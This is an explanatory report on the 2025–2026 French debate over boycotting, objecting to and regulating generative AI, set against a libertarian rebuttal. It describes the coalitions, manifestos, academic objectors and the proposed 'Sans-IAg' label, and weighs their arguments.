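# Left-wing calls to boycott AI in France and the libertarian reply, 2026

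## The dispute, the people in it and the words they use

On 18 June 2026 the Paris daily Le Monde published a call by about 150 French writers, artists, lawyers and politicians for a boycott of consumer generative AI, as Clubic's *Annie Ernaux, Hervé Le Tellier, Enki Bilal... Près de 150 personnalités* (2026) reported. The next day the free-market news site Contrepoints published a rebuttal, Carbon's *Quand les gauchistes veulent boycotter l’intelligence artificielle !* (2026), which mocked the signatories as people with petitions in their blood and warned against holding AI back in France. Much of the dispute depends on a few words, several of which are easily misunderstood in English.

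### Generative AI, chosen and imposed

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, from the American firm OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the assistant of the French firm Mistral are similar. The text tools run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of human writing to predict which words are likely to come next. Wikipedia is one of the main sources of that writing, according to Vermeirsche and Sanjuan in *L’IA générative, un nouveau Wikipédia ?*. They object that the models produce plausible text that is often imprecise and sometimes wrong, and that outsiders cannot trace how it was produced, whereas Wikipedia's editors debate in public. Writers and illustrators are so prominent among the critics because their published work is used to train the software.

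The June call concerns "IA générative grand public" (consumer generative AI), meaning tools that private individuals use by choice. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday can stop, but an employee often can't, because the employer decides whether to use AI at work. A member of parliament described one such case in a question published by the Assemblée nationale. Ebra, France's largest regional newspaper group, owned by the bank Crédit Mutuel, began testing AI in its newsrooms in November 2023. Less than three years later, it announced a plan to cut 400 jobs, half of them in the editorial teams, and gave the general adoption of AI as the reason. The MP acknowledged that this reason might be a pretext, and cited a Treasury note to that effect.

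People also encounter a good deal of AI that they neither chose nor were forced to use by a boss. Clubic's *Boycotter l’IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026) lists search engines, office software, customer service, phones and televisions as places where AI now appears without users asking for it. The state is adding to the list. In the week of the June call, the government released 655 million euros to speed up AI in public administration, according to a press summary on the news aggregator Ground News' *IA Generative* (2026). The same summary limits the boycott to people who are not obliged to use the tools. This is a newspaper's interpretation, but it fits the phrase "grand public", and it means that the call does not cover AI at work.

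### Four positions that run together

People in France who object to AI ask for at least four different things, sometimes in the same text.

A boycott is an organised, voluntary refusal by consumers to buy or use something, meant to change what its makers or the state do. It therefore needs many participants, and one can judge it by its results. The June signatories called for one "sans attendre que le législateur bâtisse des digues" (without waiting for lawmakers to build dykes), as Clubic quoted them. Carbon rendered this as "en attendant que" (until lawmakers build them). The difference is small, and in both versions the signatories wanted legislation as well as a boycott.

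Conscientious objection, a term taken from the refusal of military service, here means refusing on principle to use generative AI, personally or professionally, whether or not this changes the market. A teacher who will not mark essays with a chatbot has done what the principle requires even if every colleague carries on. The objector mostly needs an employer, a university or a client to accept the refusal. The idea was circulating in French universities well before the boycott. In *IAg et ESR*, a set of slides on generative AI in higher education and research, Maraninchi (2026) refers readers to a November 2025 text, "Face à l'IA générative, l'objection de conscience", and to one from February 2025 on why its author does not use ChatGPT. Maraninchi says the talk will argue only the case against, to rebalance the discussion, and adds that three and a half years of mass use is a short time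 for settled research on the social effects.

Whole institutions can also refuse AI. AgoraVox's *Plaidoyer pour un label Sans-IAg* (2026) reproduces a plea by the activist group Scientifiques en rébellion (Scientists in Rebellion) for a "no generative AI" label in teaching, culture, journalism, research and business. Such a label is a form of objection because it records what a profession will not do, but it would also work like a boycott by helping customers choose where to spend their money. The picture above the republished plea is credited to "Pressenza / IA", which suggests that it was made with AI and that keeping to the label would take some care.

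Calls for regulation are directed at lawmakers and, through them, AI firms. They don't require anything of users, and their supporters may use the tools every day. Many of the demands from authors are for regulation. In April 2026 La Scam, a society that collects royalties for authors, circulated its *Appel à mobilisation face à l'IA générative* (2026), in which authors and artists set out to defend their rights against AI. A novelist can want payment for the use of a book in training and have no objection to the software once paid.

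A halt to development is the most drastic of the four, and its best-known version came from inside the technology world. In March 2023 Elon Musk and a number of AI experts, fearing a loss of control over the technology, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. French critics on the left have tended not to adopt that reasoning. La Vie des idées (2025), an online review of ideas, treats the letter's talk of "digital minds" that threaten humanity as mythology, along with the prophecy of a coming superintelligence. The June call is based on more immediate worries about jobs, young people's thinking and electricity.

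Some texts are hard to sort this way. Le Monde's *L’intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (2025) is a statement by Hiatus, a coalition of more than twenty organisations, including the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (Human Rights League). The coalition urged people to resist the mass deployment of AI, which could mean personal refusal, new laws, or a fight against a particular project.

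These distinctions matter for judging the reply as well as the call. Carbon treats the boycott as an application of the precautionary principle, the French constitutional rule on how public authorities should act when a grave environmental risk is uncertain. That criticism can apply to the demand for dykes. It is much harder to apply to a private person who stops using a chatbot, since a believer in free markets would normally leave that choice to the customer.

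### "Libéral", "gauchiste", "tribune"

A French "libéral" favours free markets and a limited state and usually stands on the right, whereas an American liberal stands left of centre. The news site Atlantico, for example, uses the description "média libéral-conservateur" on pages such as its author page *Philippe Silberzahn*, which an American reader would take for a contradiction. The closest English terms for "libéral" are "classical liberal" and, for the more radical, "libertarian". French also distinguishes "libertaire", which belongs to the anarchist left, from "libertarien", which means a free-market libertarian.

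French liberals complain that their compatriots misunderstand them too. The *Journal des Libertés*, IES Europe's quarterly on classical liberal thought, regrets that the public reduces the "liberal" to a supporter of laissez-faire who thinks the market is close to paradise. The complaint has some basis. In 2022 Contrepoints listed attacks on free speech and lives "surveillées et fichées" (watched and put on file) among the country's ills, as La Quadrature du Net might have done. Who counts as a liberal is also disputed. Carbon calls one signatory, the writer Gaspard Koenig, an "ex-prétendu libéral" (former so-called liberal) who has turned environmentalist.

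"Gauchiste" is an almost always pejorative term for the radical left, and "leftist" is a little too mild as a translation. Carbon uses it in the title and, in the text, calls the novelist Annie Ernaux a "mélenchoniste", a more pointed word for a follower of the radical-left politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon. "Gauchiste" describes the signatories as a whole only loosely, since they included a communist senator but also Koenig and Françoise Nyssen, Emmanuel Macron's first culture minister.

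A "tribune" is a signed opinion column by people from outside the newspaper. Dozens or hundreds of people may sign a collective tribune, and their names carry as much weight as the argument. Tribunes are common in French politics, and AI has become a regular subject. The La Scam text was a tribune, as was an appeal that went online on 12 June, six days before the call in Le Monde. Choppin (2026), in *Festival d'Annecy 2026*, reported that Les Intervales, an association that fights abuse and discrimination, issued the appeal, asking the organisers of the Annecy animation festival to take a position on generative AI.

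Carbon calls all such texts petitions and lists other recent ones somewhat wearily. Authors at the publisher Grasset protested at the dismissal of its chief executive. People in the film industry opposed the purchase of 34% of the cinema chain UGC by Canal+, the businessman Vincent Bolloré's television group. Musicians declared themselves "in resistance" against the far right and complained in passing that AI was meant to capture the value artists produce. Strictly, a petition collects signatures from anybody, while a tribune is usually published with a list of names already chosen. A tribune is therefore fairly good evidence of who is willing to support a view in public, but poor evidence of how many people share it.

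### Contrepoints and its owner

Contrepoints describes itself as a "journal d'actualité libéral", a liberal news journal. According to Contrepoints, the association Libéraux.org created it in 2009 and named it in homage to Contrepoint, a review that the philosopher Raymond Aron had supported after May 1968, when Sartre, Althusser and Beauvoir were leading influences on intellectual life. The earlier review, spelled without the final s, ran from 1970 to 1976.

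For years the site was small and relied largely on volunteers. Contrepoints' *Rapport 2022* (2022), a brochure for donors, estimates the year's income at 140,000 euros and its costs at 135,000. The paid staff were one full-time journalist and one full-time editor under an editor-in-chief, and more than a thousand people had written for the site unpaid. It published about 2,500 articles a year and counted 4.7 million readers in 2021. Its managers told donors that the audience had fallen after the Covid lockdowns ended and that the editorial strategy would have to change.

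Contrepoints, which ran the rebuttal of 19 June, is published by a free-market think tank, the Institut de Recherches Économiques et Fiscales (IREF). It merged in 2024 with IREF's daily letter, La Lettre des Libertés, and IREF has published the combined title since then. The site's legal notice, *Mentions légales*, names IREF as the publisher and Jean-Philippe Delsol as the director of publication, and a banner on the site calls Contrepoints "le média libéral de l'IREF". IREF's director, Nicolas Lecaussin, also writes for Contrepoints. Contrepoints' page on him lists at least five of his articles between 20 May and 4 June 2026, along with three books he wrote with Delsol, one of them an attack on the economist Thomas Piketty.

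IREF, which publishes Contrepoints, says it is funded only by private gifts and refuses all subsidies. Neither the site's presentation page nor its legal notice names a donor. The "no subsidy" claim also needs a small qualification, at least for the years before the merger. In 2022 donors could take 66% of a gift off their income tax, so giving 100 euros to Contrepoints cost them 34. The 2022 brochure also lists a "Trade & Prosperity Grant" from 2020, without an amount.

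Le Monde has counted Contrepoints among the most prominent libertarian sites in France, while the Pew Research Center and the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, have classed it as centre-right and classical liberal. Its published principles fit the second description better. They put liberty, responsibility and property first, but they leave the state in charge of security, justice and peace, and let it step in where individuals and their communities cannot manage. The tone is more combative than the principles. On its subscription page, Contrepoints promises news free of all ideological influence, but also an alternative to media that spread "collectivistes ou woke" ideas.

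Contrepoints gives no biography of Philbert Carbon, who wrote the rebuttal. Its page on him only lists his articles, at least nine of them published between 23 April and 7 June 2026. Most are about public spending, civil servants and pensions, but he had written about AI before the rebuttal. In an article from 3 May, he asks whether AI will put an end to the simplification of bureaucracy. The rebuttal appeared in June in "Les pendules à l'heure" (roughly "setting the record straight"), a column of short polemics, and takes about two minutes to read.

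### Parties and media in the dispute

The parties, from left to centre:

- La France insoumise (LFI) is Mélenchon's radical-left movement.
- The Parti communiste français (PCF) is older and smaller, and has its own senators.
- Les Écologistes are the French green party.
- The Parti socialiste is the main party of the centre-left.
- Renaissance is the centrist party of President Macron, who hosted the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

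The media:

- Le Monde is a centre-left national daily and a favourite place for collective columns.
- L'Insoumission is an online outlet close to LFI.
- Nos Révolutions is a communist outlet that joined L'Insoumission in September 2026 to publish Fevrier (2026), in *Faut-il arrêter l’IA… ou la socialiser ?*, on whether to stop AI or bring it under collective ownership.
- Politis is a left-wing weekly.
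- AgoraVox is a "citizen media" site that publishes outside contributors.
- Clubic is a consumer technology site.
- Atlantico is a general news site of the liberal-conservative right.

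## February 2025 to spring 2026: resistance before the boycott

On 10 and 11 February 2025, the French presidency gathered heads of state and technology executives at the Grand Palais in Paris for an international summit on AI. Investment was a large part of the summit. Days earlier, the news channel BFM TV had reported that the United Arab Emirates would build a giant AI data centre in France for 30 to 50 billion euros. Critics responded with two jointly signed opinion pieces in Le Monde and a counter-summit.

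### The Hiatus manifesto

The coalition Hiatus published its founding text in Le Monde on 6 February and launched officially the next day. The launch notice promised joint actions over the following months, and *Pour résister à l'IA et son monde !* (jmfouquer, 2025) passed it on to readers of the left-wing movement Ensemble! Representatives of 22 organisations, none of them a political party, signed the full version of the founding text, Hiatus' *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux*. La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH) are the best known. The others include the trade union federation Solidaires, a judges' union, the anti-globalisation network Attac, and L'Atelier Paysan, a cooperative that helps farmers build their own machines.

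Hiatus treats AI as an "industrial paradigm", so its charges cover the whole chain behind the software. More powerful chips and more data centres require more mining, water and energy. The people who build and maintain the systems, particularly in the global South, work in what the coalition calls neo-colonial conditions. Employers and administrations then impose AI with little thought for human rights, which worsens discrimination by gender, class and race. From farming to the arts, workers lose skills and control over their tools, while managers gain more control over workers. In public services, AI works "in symbiosis" with austerity. Hiatus doesn't explain how, but presumably automation gives governments a reason to cut staff, and the cuts then make automation look necessary.

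The manifesto makes most of these charges through questions beginning "how can we ignore" or "how can we fail to see", without figures, cases or references. A reader who doubts the charges therefore has nothing to check, although a short manifesto can hardly prove everything.

The coalition is just as critical of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, adopted in 2024. Hiatus argues that governments present it as effective regulation when its real purpose is to promote a booming market. The Act's first article partly supports this, since its aims include the functioning of the EU's internal market and the uptake of trustworthy AI. But Hiatus doesn't mention that the same article also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, or that the Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. Those bans took effect on 2 February 2025, four days before the manifesto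 appeared.

Hiatus also rejects the argument that Europe must keep up with the United States and China in AI. It thinks Europe is too far behind to catch up, so public money spent on trying is wasted. This is hard to reconcile with its complaint that AI makes public services technologically dependent. If Europe stops building AI but its public administrations keep using it, they will depend even more on foreign suppliers. The two positions are compatible only if those administrations use much less AI.

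Hiatus demands democratic control of AI and a "limitation drastique de ses usages" (drastic limit on its uses), but allows that some specific applications might serve the general interest. It does not say who would decide which ones, or how.

### Amnesty's column and the case for binding rules

Shortly before the summit, Amnesty International, the LDH and other groups made a neighbouring case in Le Monde's *L’appel d’une centaine d’ONG*. They shared many of Hiatus's complaints, including the link with austerity, and added one of their own, that looking only at future existential risks is a decoy. Unlike Hiatus, they gave examples:

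- An algorithm at the Austrian employment service declined to steer women towards computing jobs.
- A program used in the United States to predict reoffending labelled black defendants "high risk" twice as often as white ones.
- France's family benefits fund profiled and discriminated against claimants.
- OpenAI paid Kenyans less than two dollars an hour to label toxic content, according to Time magazine. Labels of this kind are used to train the filters that keep a chatbot from producing such text.

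Only the last of these concerns generative AI. The other three are scoring or sorting systems that institutions apply to people who have no say. They are good evidence that automated decisions can discriminate, but have almost no bearing on whether somebody should stop using ChatGPT. The column does have a section on generative AI, but one of its most striking figures, that 96% of deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) are non-consensual sexual content, comes from a 2019 report, three years before ChatGPT came out.

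The two columns differed on the remedy. The Amnesty group saw the AI Act as a flawed protection that lawmakers should strengthen. It considered the Act too weak on surveillance and predictive policing, and objected that it did nothing about surveillance tools that European firms sell abroad. The group wanted a binding framework, drawn up democratically and with the communities most affected. Hiatus had little faith in that kind of law and wanted to resist deployment itself.

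The calls for regulation and for resistance differ less than those labels suggest. The Amnesty group wrote that everyone should be able to choose the direction AI takes, "quitte à les refuser" (even if that means refusing some developments). Hiatus wanted a drastic limit on uses, which it could hardly get without legislation. The LDH signed both texts within days of each other and apparently saw no contradiction.

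### Bortzmeyer: is AI the right target?

Stéphane Bortzmeyer, a French internet engineer, raised an early objection on 9 February. He wrote that he generally agreed with the signatory organisations but thought they had missed the target. In *Faut-il critiquer l’IA ?* (Bortzmeyer, 2025), he complains that Hiatus blames AI for faults that belong to digital technology in general, or to politics.

Bortzmeyer answers the charge that institutions impose AI without regard for human rights by saying that the same is true of all digital technology and of every technical innovation. On austerity, he points out that the state was damaging public services well before the AI boom, often in the name of putting procedures online. His example is ANEF, the website through which foreigners apply for French residence permits. The Défenseure des droits, the state's independent rights ombudsman, had found that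 the site caused serious and widespread violations of rights.

He also thinks critics such as Hiatus make the same mistake as AI enthusiasts in assuming that "AI" is one distinct thing that marks a break with the past. Bortzmeyer considers it mostly a marketing term with no precise definition. He accepts that language models exist and have improved greatly, but doubts that they change the questions people were already asking about computing.

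Part of this is unfair to the manifesto. Hiatus begins by placing AI in more than fifty years of promises about computerisation, and mostly uses the verbs "prolong", "amplify" and "intensify". Writing that AI works together with austerity doesn't imply that AI started it. Bortzmeyer's doubt about novelty is also dated. By June 2026, Maraninchi (2026), an opponent of generative AI tools, was warning in *Peut-on utiliser les IA génératives (IAg) dans l’enseignement supérieur et la recherche ?* that they were no longer just machines for making sentences. They search for recent information, and "agents" built on them combine several pieces of ordinary software to carry out tasks.

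His point about remedies is harder to answer. If the trouble with residence permits is that the state closed its counters and replaced them with a bad website, limiting AI will not reopen the counters. The same applies to several of Amnesty's examples, where the harm came from an institution's decision to profile claimants. A campaign against "AI" can therefore win its demand without solving the original problem. Later university campaigners used a narrower term, "generative AI", which at least makes clear what they are refusing.

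### The counter-summit of 10 February

While the official summit opened at the Grand Palais, opponents met that afternoon at the nearby Théâtre de la Concorde. Éric Sadin, a philosopher who writes about digital technology, designed the event and organised it with the Syndicat national des journalistes (SNJ), a journalists' union. They called it "Pour un humanisme de notre temps" (For a humanism of our time). According to Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices (2025), a joint body of artists' and authors' organisations, it had seven themes: the environment, education, public services, writing, information, image and voice. The organisers regarded the official programme as promotion without critical reflection, so they wanted people in the affected occupations to testify about concrete effects on their work.

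Nineteen artists' and authors' organisations signed a statement of support. They opposed the plundering of works, the growing insecurity of the people who make them, and cultural impoverishment. The signatories included four translators' groups and organisations representing screenwriters, photographers, illustrators, composers and sculptors.

Translators complained that publishers and studios can now ask them to correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. *IA génératives dans l'administration (universitaire)* (Maraninchi, 2026) cites one of the four groups, En chair et en os (In flesh and blood), on the difference between the two jobs. Translating means rewriting a text, while the new task is inspection. A translator can keep the job and still lose the part of it that required a writer, which is what Hiatus meant by deskilling.

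AI was already a practical issue for journalists, because the regional press group Ebra had been testing it in its newsrooms since late 2023. The secondary-school teachers' union SNES-FSU had signed the Hiatus manifesto. Its undated leaflet *Intelligence artificielle (IA)* describes labour organisations trying to turn worry into resistance, and argues that the gloomy forecasts for skilled work may not come true if the balance of power shifts. This trade-union approach relies on workers bargaining collectively with an employer, and it hardly matters whether they use a chatbot at home.

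### A computer scientist who says no

At universities, this general resistance became something individuals could act on in their daily work. Florence Maraninchi, a computer scientist in Grenoble, published "Pourquoi je n'utilise pas ChatGPT ?" (Why I don't use ChatGPT) in the month of the summit. She has worked for more than 25 years on the safety of critical embedded systems, computers built into equipment where a failure can be dangerous, and has followed large language models since 2020. She later developed her argument in talks to university staff.

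Maraninchi's first reasons come from her field. The makers of a critical system must specify what it should do and show that it does so before anyone relies on it, and outsiders should be able to audit their work. She asks who does this for generative AI, and insists that the seller bears the burden of proof.

Others overlap with Hiatus: the environmental impact, and the work of people who read hateful text all day to train filters to block it. She is more careful with numbers than many critics. She warns against the popular estimates of how much water a single ChatGPT query uses, which range from a fifteenth of a teaspoon to half a litre, because they are not measurements and rest on many assumptions. She would rather look at the whole infrastructure.

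Maraninchi also argues that AI answers are hard to check. She gives the example of INRAE, the national agricultural research institute, whose user guide recommends AI assistants because they can summarise information for people who don't know a field's vocabulary. INRAE also warns users that answers may be wrong, makes them solely responsible for what they produce, and tells them to compare sources. Maraninchi sees a basic contradiction, because someone who doesn't know the vocabulary is badly placed to spot a mistake. Comparing sources also gets harder as AI-written pages fill the web and search engines put AI summaries in front of the originals.

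This is a good argument about the open web, but it is weaker for researchers, who can still use journals and libraries. She notes, however, that AI is also filling journals with polished papers of little merit.

Her example of meeting minutes is less convincing. She argues that if a meeting matters, somebody must take notes anyway and check the automatic record closely, and that otherwise nobody will read the record. But for plenty of meetings in between, a rough summary is useful and those who attended can correct it. She adds that there is no reason to expect a language model to be able to summarise, and cites a blog post from May 2024. Models had changed a great deal by the time of her talk in April 2026.

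She concludes that generative AI should not be used at all in research, teaching or administration. In reply to the objection that students need to learn the tools, she argues that if AI is "just a tool", they can pick it up once they have a job. If it is a deep transformation of society, she considers adopting it everywhere at once a large gamble, and thinks universities should discuss it democratically and leave people a choice. The first argument probably underrates how much practice it takes to use AI well. The second is harder to dismiss, and one can accept it without sharing her view of the technology.

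She also told administrators that, in a shared information space, using AI at work is no more an individual freedom than smoking in a shared office. Her examples of "passive" exposure include hollow application letters that staff must read and constant suspicion of student work. How far the comparison holds depends on how bad those effects are. But if she is right, abstaining individually doesn't protect anyone from the effects of colleagues' AI use, so objectors need to act together.

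### Conscientious objection, with 3,400 signatures

At the end of 2025, members of Atécopol, the Atelier d'écologie politique (Political Ecology Workshop), a researchers' collective in Toulouse, wrote "Face à l'IA générative, l'objection de conscience" (Facing generative AI, conscientious objection). Maraninchi dates it to November, while *IAg*, a University of Montpellier page for a radio programme with three of the signatories, gives December. After six months, the text had 3,400 signatures from people in higher education, research and the school system.

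That is a respectable number, given that signing meant opposing one's own institution's plans, but it is a small share of the well over a million people who work in French schools and universities. The three who went on the Montpellier programme were a computer scientist, a mathematician and a management researcher. Their involvement, along with Maraninchi's, makes it difficult to attribute the movement to literary people who are afraid of machines.

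Signatories declare a conscientious objection to "the deployment of generative AI technologies in our institutions", which they consider incompatible with the values of rationality and humanism that universities are supposed to represent. Each person refuses individually, and the refusal becomes collective because they make it public. The declaration is about working life, so a signatory who uses a chatbot at home may be inconsistent but has not obviously broken the pledge. It binds only those who sign it. The idea of a rule for others came later. For instance, La Relève et La Peste's *Des centaines de scientifiques appellent au boycott de l’IA générative* (2026) reported in November 2026 that several hundred scientists had appealed to doctoral schools to keep generative AI out of theses.

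Benoît Labourdette, who runs creative workshops with AI tools, replied to the text on 30 December in *The Dead End of Digital Conscientious Objection* (Labourdette, 2025). He argues that nobody can really withdraw, because AI already processes people's administrative files and runs in their phones, and anyone who uses GPS is using it. He thinks people understand these tools by using them critically, preferably in open-source versions on their own computers. In his view, objectors stay ignorant of their enemy and leave the technology to merchants.

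The GPS example doesn't work against this text, which concerns generative AI in schools and universities. A lecturer can use GPS and still refuse to write a course with a chatbot. Maraninchi's career also shows that refusal doesn't have to mean ignorance. Labourdette's argument about influence is stronger, because a university choosing its tools will probably consult the people who are willing to use them.

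Some universities have been building their own AI tools. In *IA dans les universités*, Collobert (2026) brought together Guillaume Carbou, an Atécopol member who lectures at Bordeaux, and Olivier Wong, the vice-president for digital affairs at Rennes. Wong shares the worry about the power of a few firms, and compares it to universities' dependence on Microsoft. Rennes has run a public alternative, RAGaRenn, since 2024, and the federation that grew out of it, IlaaS, now has 80 member institutions. Wong wants tools that are economical, transparent and locally hosted.

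Carbou answers that a more ethical AI would not settle the main question, which is whether universities need to bring these tools into general use at all. He thinks there is still time to decide, because their use is recent and not yet fully part of working habits. In the essay *En finir avec la neutralité de l'IA*, he also attacks the idea that AI is a neutral tool, like a knife that can cut a potato or threaten someone. If AI is neutral, a university's job is to teach good use and buy from a decent supplier. But if its design favours certain ends, such as producing more text faster, even careful users will serve those ends, and refusal begins to make sense. Wong's project is a fair test of this second view, because a public model doesn't have to be designed for a private firm's ends.

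The unions left themselves more options than the objectors did. In June 2026 SNESUP-FSU (2026), a union of university teachers, opposed "tout usage massif" (any mass use) of AI in higher education, citing resources and bias, but the same text also complained about unequal access to the best paid-for tools. An objector would have little reason to mind that inequality, but a union has to represent members who use AI as well as those who refuse it.

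### Nobody had asked the public

By spring 2026 the objection had spread beyond Toulouse. On 1 March Le Monde published an article about teachers who were choosing to object, and in April the authors' society La Scam launched its own appeal over authors' rights. These campaigns targeted governments, employers, colleagues or AI firms, and none asked the millions of people who used a chatbot by choice to stop.

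Hiatus had come closest. Its manifesto mentions households as places where "we are pushed" to adopt AI for convenience. It presents people at home as targets of the industry and gives them no part in resisting it. Its members did not treat abstention as a duty either. In May 2025 Framasoft (2025), a free-software association that had signed the manifesto, opened a talk on AI and capitalism by asking for a show of hands on four positions, ranging from "Il faut à tout prix ne pas l'utiliser !" (we must avoid using it at all costs) to daily use that changes one's life. Framasoft had asked people not to judge each other for their answers.

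## June 2026: the calls to boycott

The first appeal of June 2026 again went to an institution. In a column put online on Friday 12 June and reported by Choppin, Les Intervales asked the Annecy animation festival and Citia, which runs it, to "se positionner" (take a position) on generative AI.

Annecy is the leading festival for animated film and has a large trade market, so studios would notice a change in its rules. The organisers could refuse films made with AI, make directors declare its use, or turn away AI firms as sponsors. The association's name presumably plays on "intervalles", the in-between drawings that connect an animator's key poses, so its interest in AI isn't surprising. Making these drawings is slow and repetitive, and a studio trying to save money might well use AI for them first.

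### A "home-made" label for human work

Scientifiques en rébellion wanted something broader, a "Sans-IAg" label for people who work without generative AI ("IAg" is short for "IA générative"). The idea reached new readers on 13 June through AgoraVox's *Plaidoyer pour un label Sans-IAg dans l'enseignement, la culture, le journalisme* (2026).

Its model is "fait maison" (home-made), a small logo that French restaurants put next to dishes cooked on the premises. The scientists recall that it appeared about ten years ago, when ready-made meals were spreading through restaurants, with no certifying body or procedure for awarding it. They see a similar need now, because readers and listeners can no longer tell whether a person or a program made an article, a piece of music or a lesson. People who have chosen to keep working without AI also have no recognised way to tell their customers.

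The comparison overlooks how "fait maison" is enforced. Restaurants decide for themselves whether a dish qualifies, but French law defines the term, and state inspectors can penalise a restaurant that misuses it. An inspector can also find factory-made lasagne in the freezer. It is much harder to prove that an illustrator used AI for a background, and programs that try to detect AI-written text make mistakes. A "Sans-IAg" label would therefore depend mostly on the honesty of the people using it. That may be enough among people who know each other's work, and the scientists do talk about helping supporters to recognise and trust one another, but it is less reassuring for a stranger buying a book online.

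They also want a network of "entirely human" creations, and point out that people use AI for illustrations, funding applications, introductory texts and literature searches as well as for the final work. The restaurant rule is less strict, since it lets a cook buy the bread and cheese.

The scientists considered the alternative of requiring everyone who uses AI to disclose it, but doubted that the practice would catch on. One reason to share their doubt is that people who use AI often have an interest in keeping quiet about it. A label needs cooperation only from people who avoid AI, and they are usually happy to say that they do.

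According to the group, the most common reason for refusing AI is that generative AI is not a neutral tool, an argument close to Carbou's. On this view, the software is inseparable from the mass plundering of creative works, the exploitation of "click workers" (people who label data for small sums) and huge, power-hungry infrastructure. Others may not want to leave human creativity to a few firms, or may want to keep skills they value. The scientists add "qu'importe" (never mind), because people can use the label whatever their reasons. Using the label is therefore easier than joining the Hiatus coalition, whose members had to agree on a long list of political charges.

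Splann !, an investigative news outlet in Brittany, signed the plea. Its editors had committed in writing eight months earlier not to publish text, images or sound made with generative AI, so signing required little change from them. Their rule is narrower than the scientists' standard, since it covers what the outlet publishes and doesn't obviously stop a reporter from using a chatbot for background research.

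Some mathematicians at the University of Lyon 1 began using the label that autumn. In Lyon 1 Université's *Label "Sans-IAg" pour les cours de mathématiques de première année* (2026), dated 3 September, they promise to prepare their lectures and exercise sheets without generative AI, and neither to use it in lectures nor to encourage or help students to use it. Students can still use a chatbot at home, although the mathematicians warn them that repeated use may reduce their ability and understanding.

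The mathematicians accept that the software gives precise and relevant answers and can apparently get full marks in a bachelor's degree. They object that a machine's answer is worth very little compared with one a student has built through long work on the concepts, and that students need the basics before they can judge the software's answers. They also want more human contact and less screen time. They don't mention the plundering of works, click workers or electricity, so the label did attract people with reasons of their own.

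### More than a thousand signatures, probably for the same label

La Relève et La Peste, an environmental news outlet, reported that more than a thousand journalists, teachers and cultural workers were calling for a boycott of generative AI. This was probably the label campaign under another name. The professions match those in the title of the plea, and Splann !'s signature shows that newsrooms were among those signing it. A Mastodon post reproduced in PulseAugur's *Professionals call for boycott of generative AI* also quotes the first words of the outlet's article as "Les scientifiques", which suggests that scientists started the campaign.

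The word "boycott" is the main reason for doubt, because the scientists had asked for a label. But La Relève et La Peste uses the word loosely. In November it also called the appeal to keep generative AI out of doctoral theses a boycott, though that appeal was about professional rules and had little to do with consumers.

The plea's authorship is also slightly unclear. AgoraVox credits Scientifiques en rébellion, while Splann ! credits Atécopol, the Toulouse researchers' collective whose members wrote the declaration of conscientious objection. Both groups may have promoted a common text, which would explain the different attributions. The plea links to Atécopol's website when it mentions reasons for refusing AI altogether.

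If this is all one campaign, the thousand signatures show support for refusing AI at work. Adding them to the 150 names in Le Monde would wrongly imply that all the signatories had asked the public to give up ChatGPT.

PulseAugur, a news aggregator, used Google's Gemini to summarise the Mastodon post. According to the summary, the signatories were worried about creative industries and employment. The post contained only a headline, a link and two other words, so the reasons given in the summary were apparently a guess. They were plausible, but they left out most of the reasons in the scientists' plea.

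### 18 June: a call to the general public

The June column came out on a Thursday, during VivaTech, the annual technology trade fair in Paris, and the day after a G7 summit in France. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, was in Paris saying that AI would create jobs. The prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, had just released the 655 million euros for AI in the state administration. One press report collected by Ground News contrasts leaders and billionaires who "push the machine" with the writers and cartoonists who oppose it.

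The contrast describes the week fairly, but the boycott did not directly affect the prime minister's plan, because deleting ChatGPT does not let anyone avoid AI in public services. Bezos was a more natural opponent, since he predicted the opposite of what the signatories feared.

Several regional papers covered the call, including Sud Ouest, Le Journal de Saône-et-Loire and Le Républicain lorrain. The last two belong to Ebra, which had blamed AI for its planned job cuts. The boycott could have very little effect on Ebra.

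### What the signatories asked people to do

The signatories asked people to stop using consumer generative AI unless somebody obliges them to use it. Plenty of employees open ChatGPT at work to save time, without any instruction from their employer, and it is unclear whether the exemption covers them. The boycott applies to them if the test is whether they have to use the software, but not if it covers only private life. The first reading seems closer to the spirit of the call, and it would make the boycott more demanding, because people would have to give up something that helps them keep up with colleagues. Freelancers are even harder to classify, because nobody orders a freelance translator to use AI, but clients may assume its use when they set their rates.

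The wording covers the French firm Mistral's assistant as well as ChatGPT. The call therefore differs from a boycott of American technology, which users could join by switching to a French or other European product.

The image of lawmakers building dykes suggests that the signatories saw legislation as the main defence and consumer refusal as an emergency measure. It leaves unclear when people could go back to using AI, because each of the signatories' worries would need a different law. Rules on redundancies might protect jobs but would not help a teenager who has stopped writing their own essays, and an age limit on chatbots would not affect the electricity supply. A boycott meant to continue until all of these laws exist could last a very long time.

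### The argument, from jobs to electricity

Carbon quotes the signatories as condemning "un projet de société", a plan for how people should live together, founded on marginalising human beings and destroying their environment. If AI is a political project, using a chatbot contributes to it in a small way, even when the chatbot works well and the user enjoys it.

The signatories' charge about harm to people starts with their fear that AI will eliminate millions of jobs. A boycott would address this only indirectly, because employers decide whether to replace staff with software. People who refuse to use a chatbot at home could influence those decisions by, for instance, reducing AI firms' income or making the technology less respectable.

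A boycott makes more sense as a response to the worry about young people. The signatories say that the young already use generative AI to excess and that it weakens their cognitive abilities. Presumably they reason that thinking takes practice, and that pupils who have a chatbot summarise and write for them get less of it. If so, anyone who stops using it benefits, even if nobody else stops. But heavy users would be hard to persuade. Ernaux, Bilal, Le Tellier and Nyssen are all over 65, and teenagers don't generally turn to Le Monde for advice. The call may have had more influence on parents and teachers.

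The signatories were also concerned about emotional dependence, according to Clubic's *Annie Ernaux, Hervé Le Tellier, Enki Bilal... Près de 150 personnalités appellent* (2026). Carbon leaves this out, although it is perhaps the best reason for aiming the boycott at consumer tools. People who turn to a chatbot for company or comfort nearly always do so privately and by choice, not because an employer requires it.

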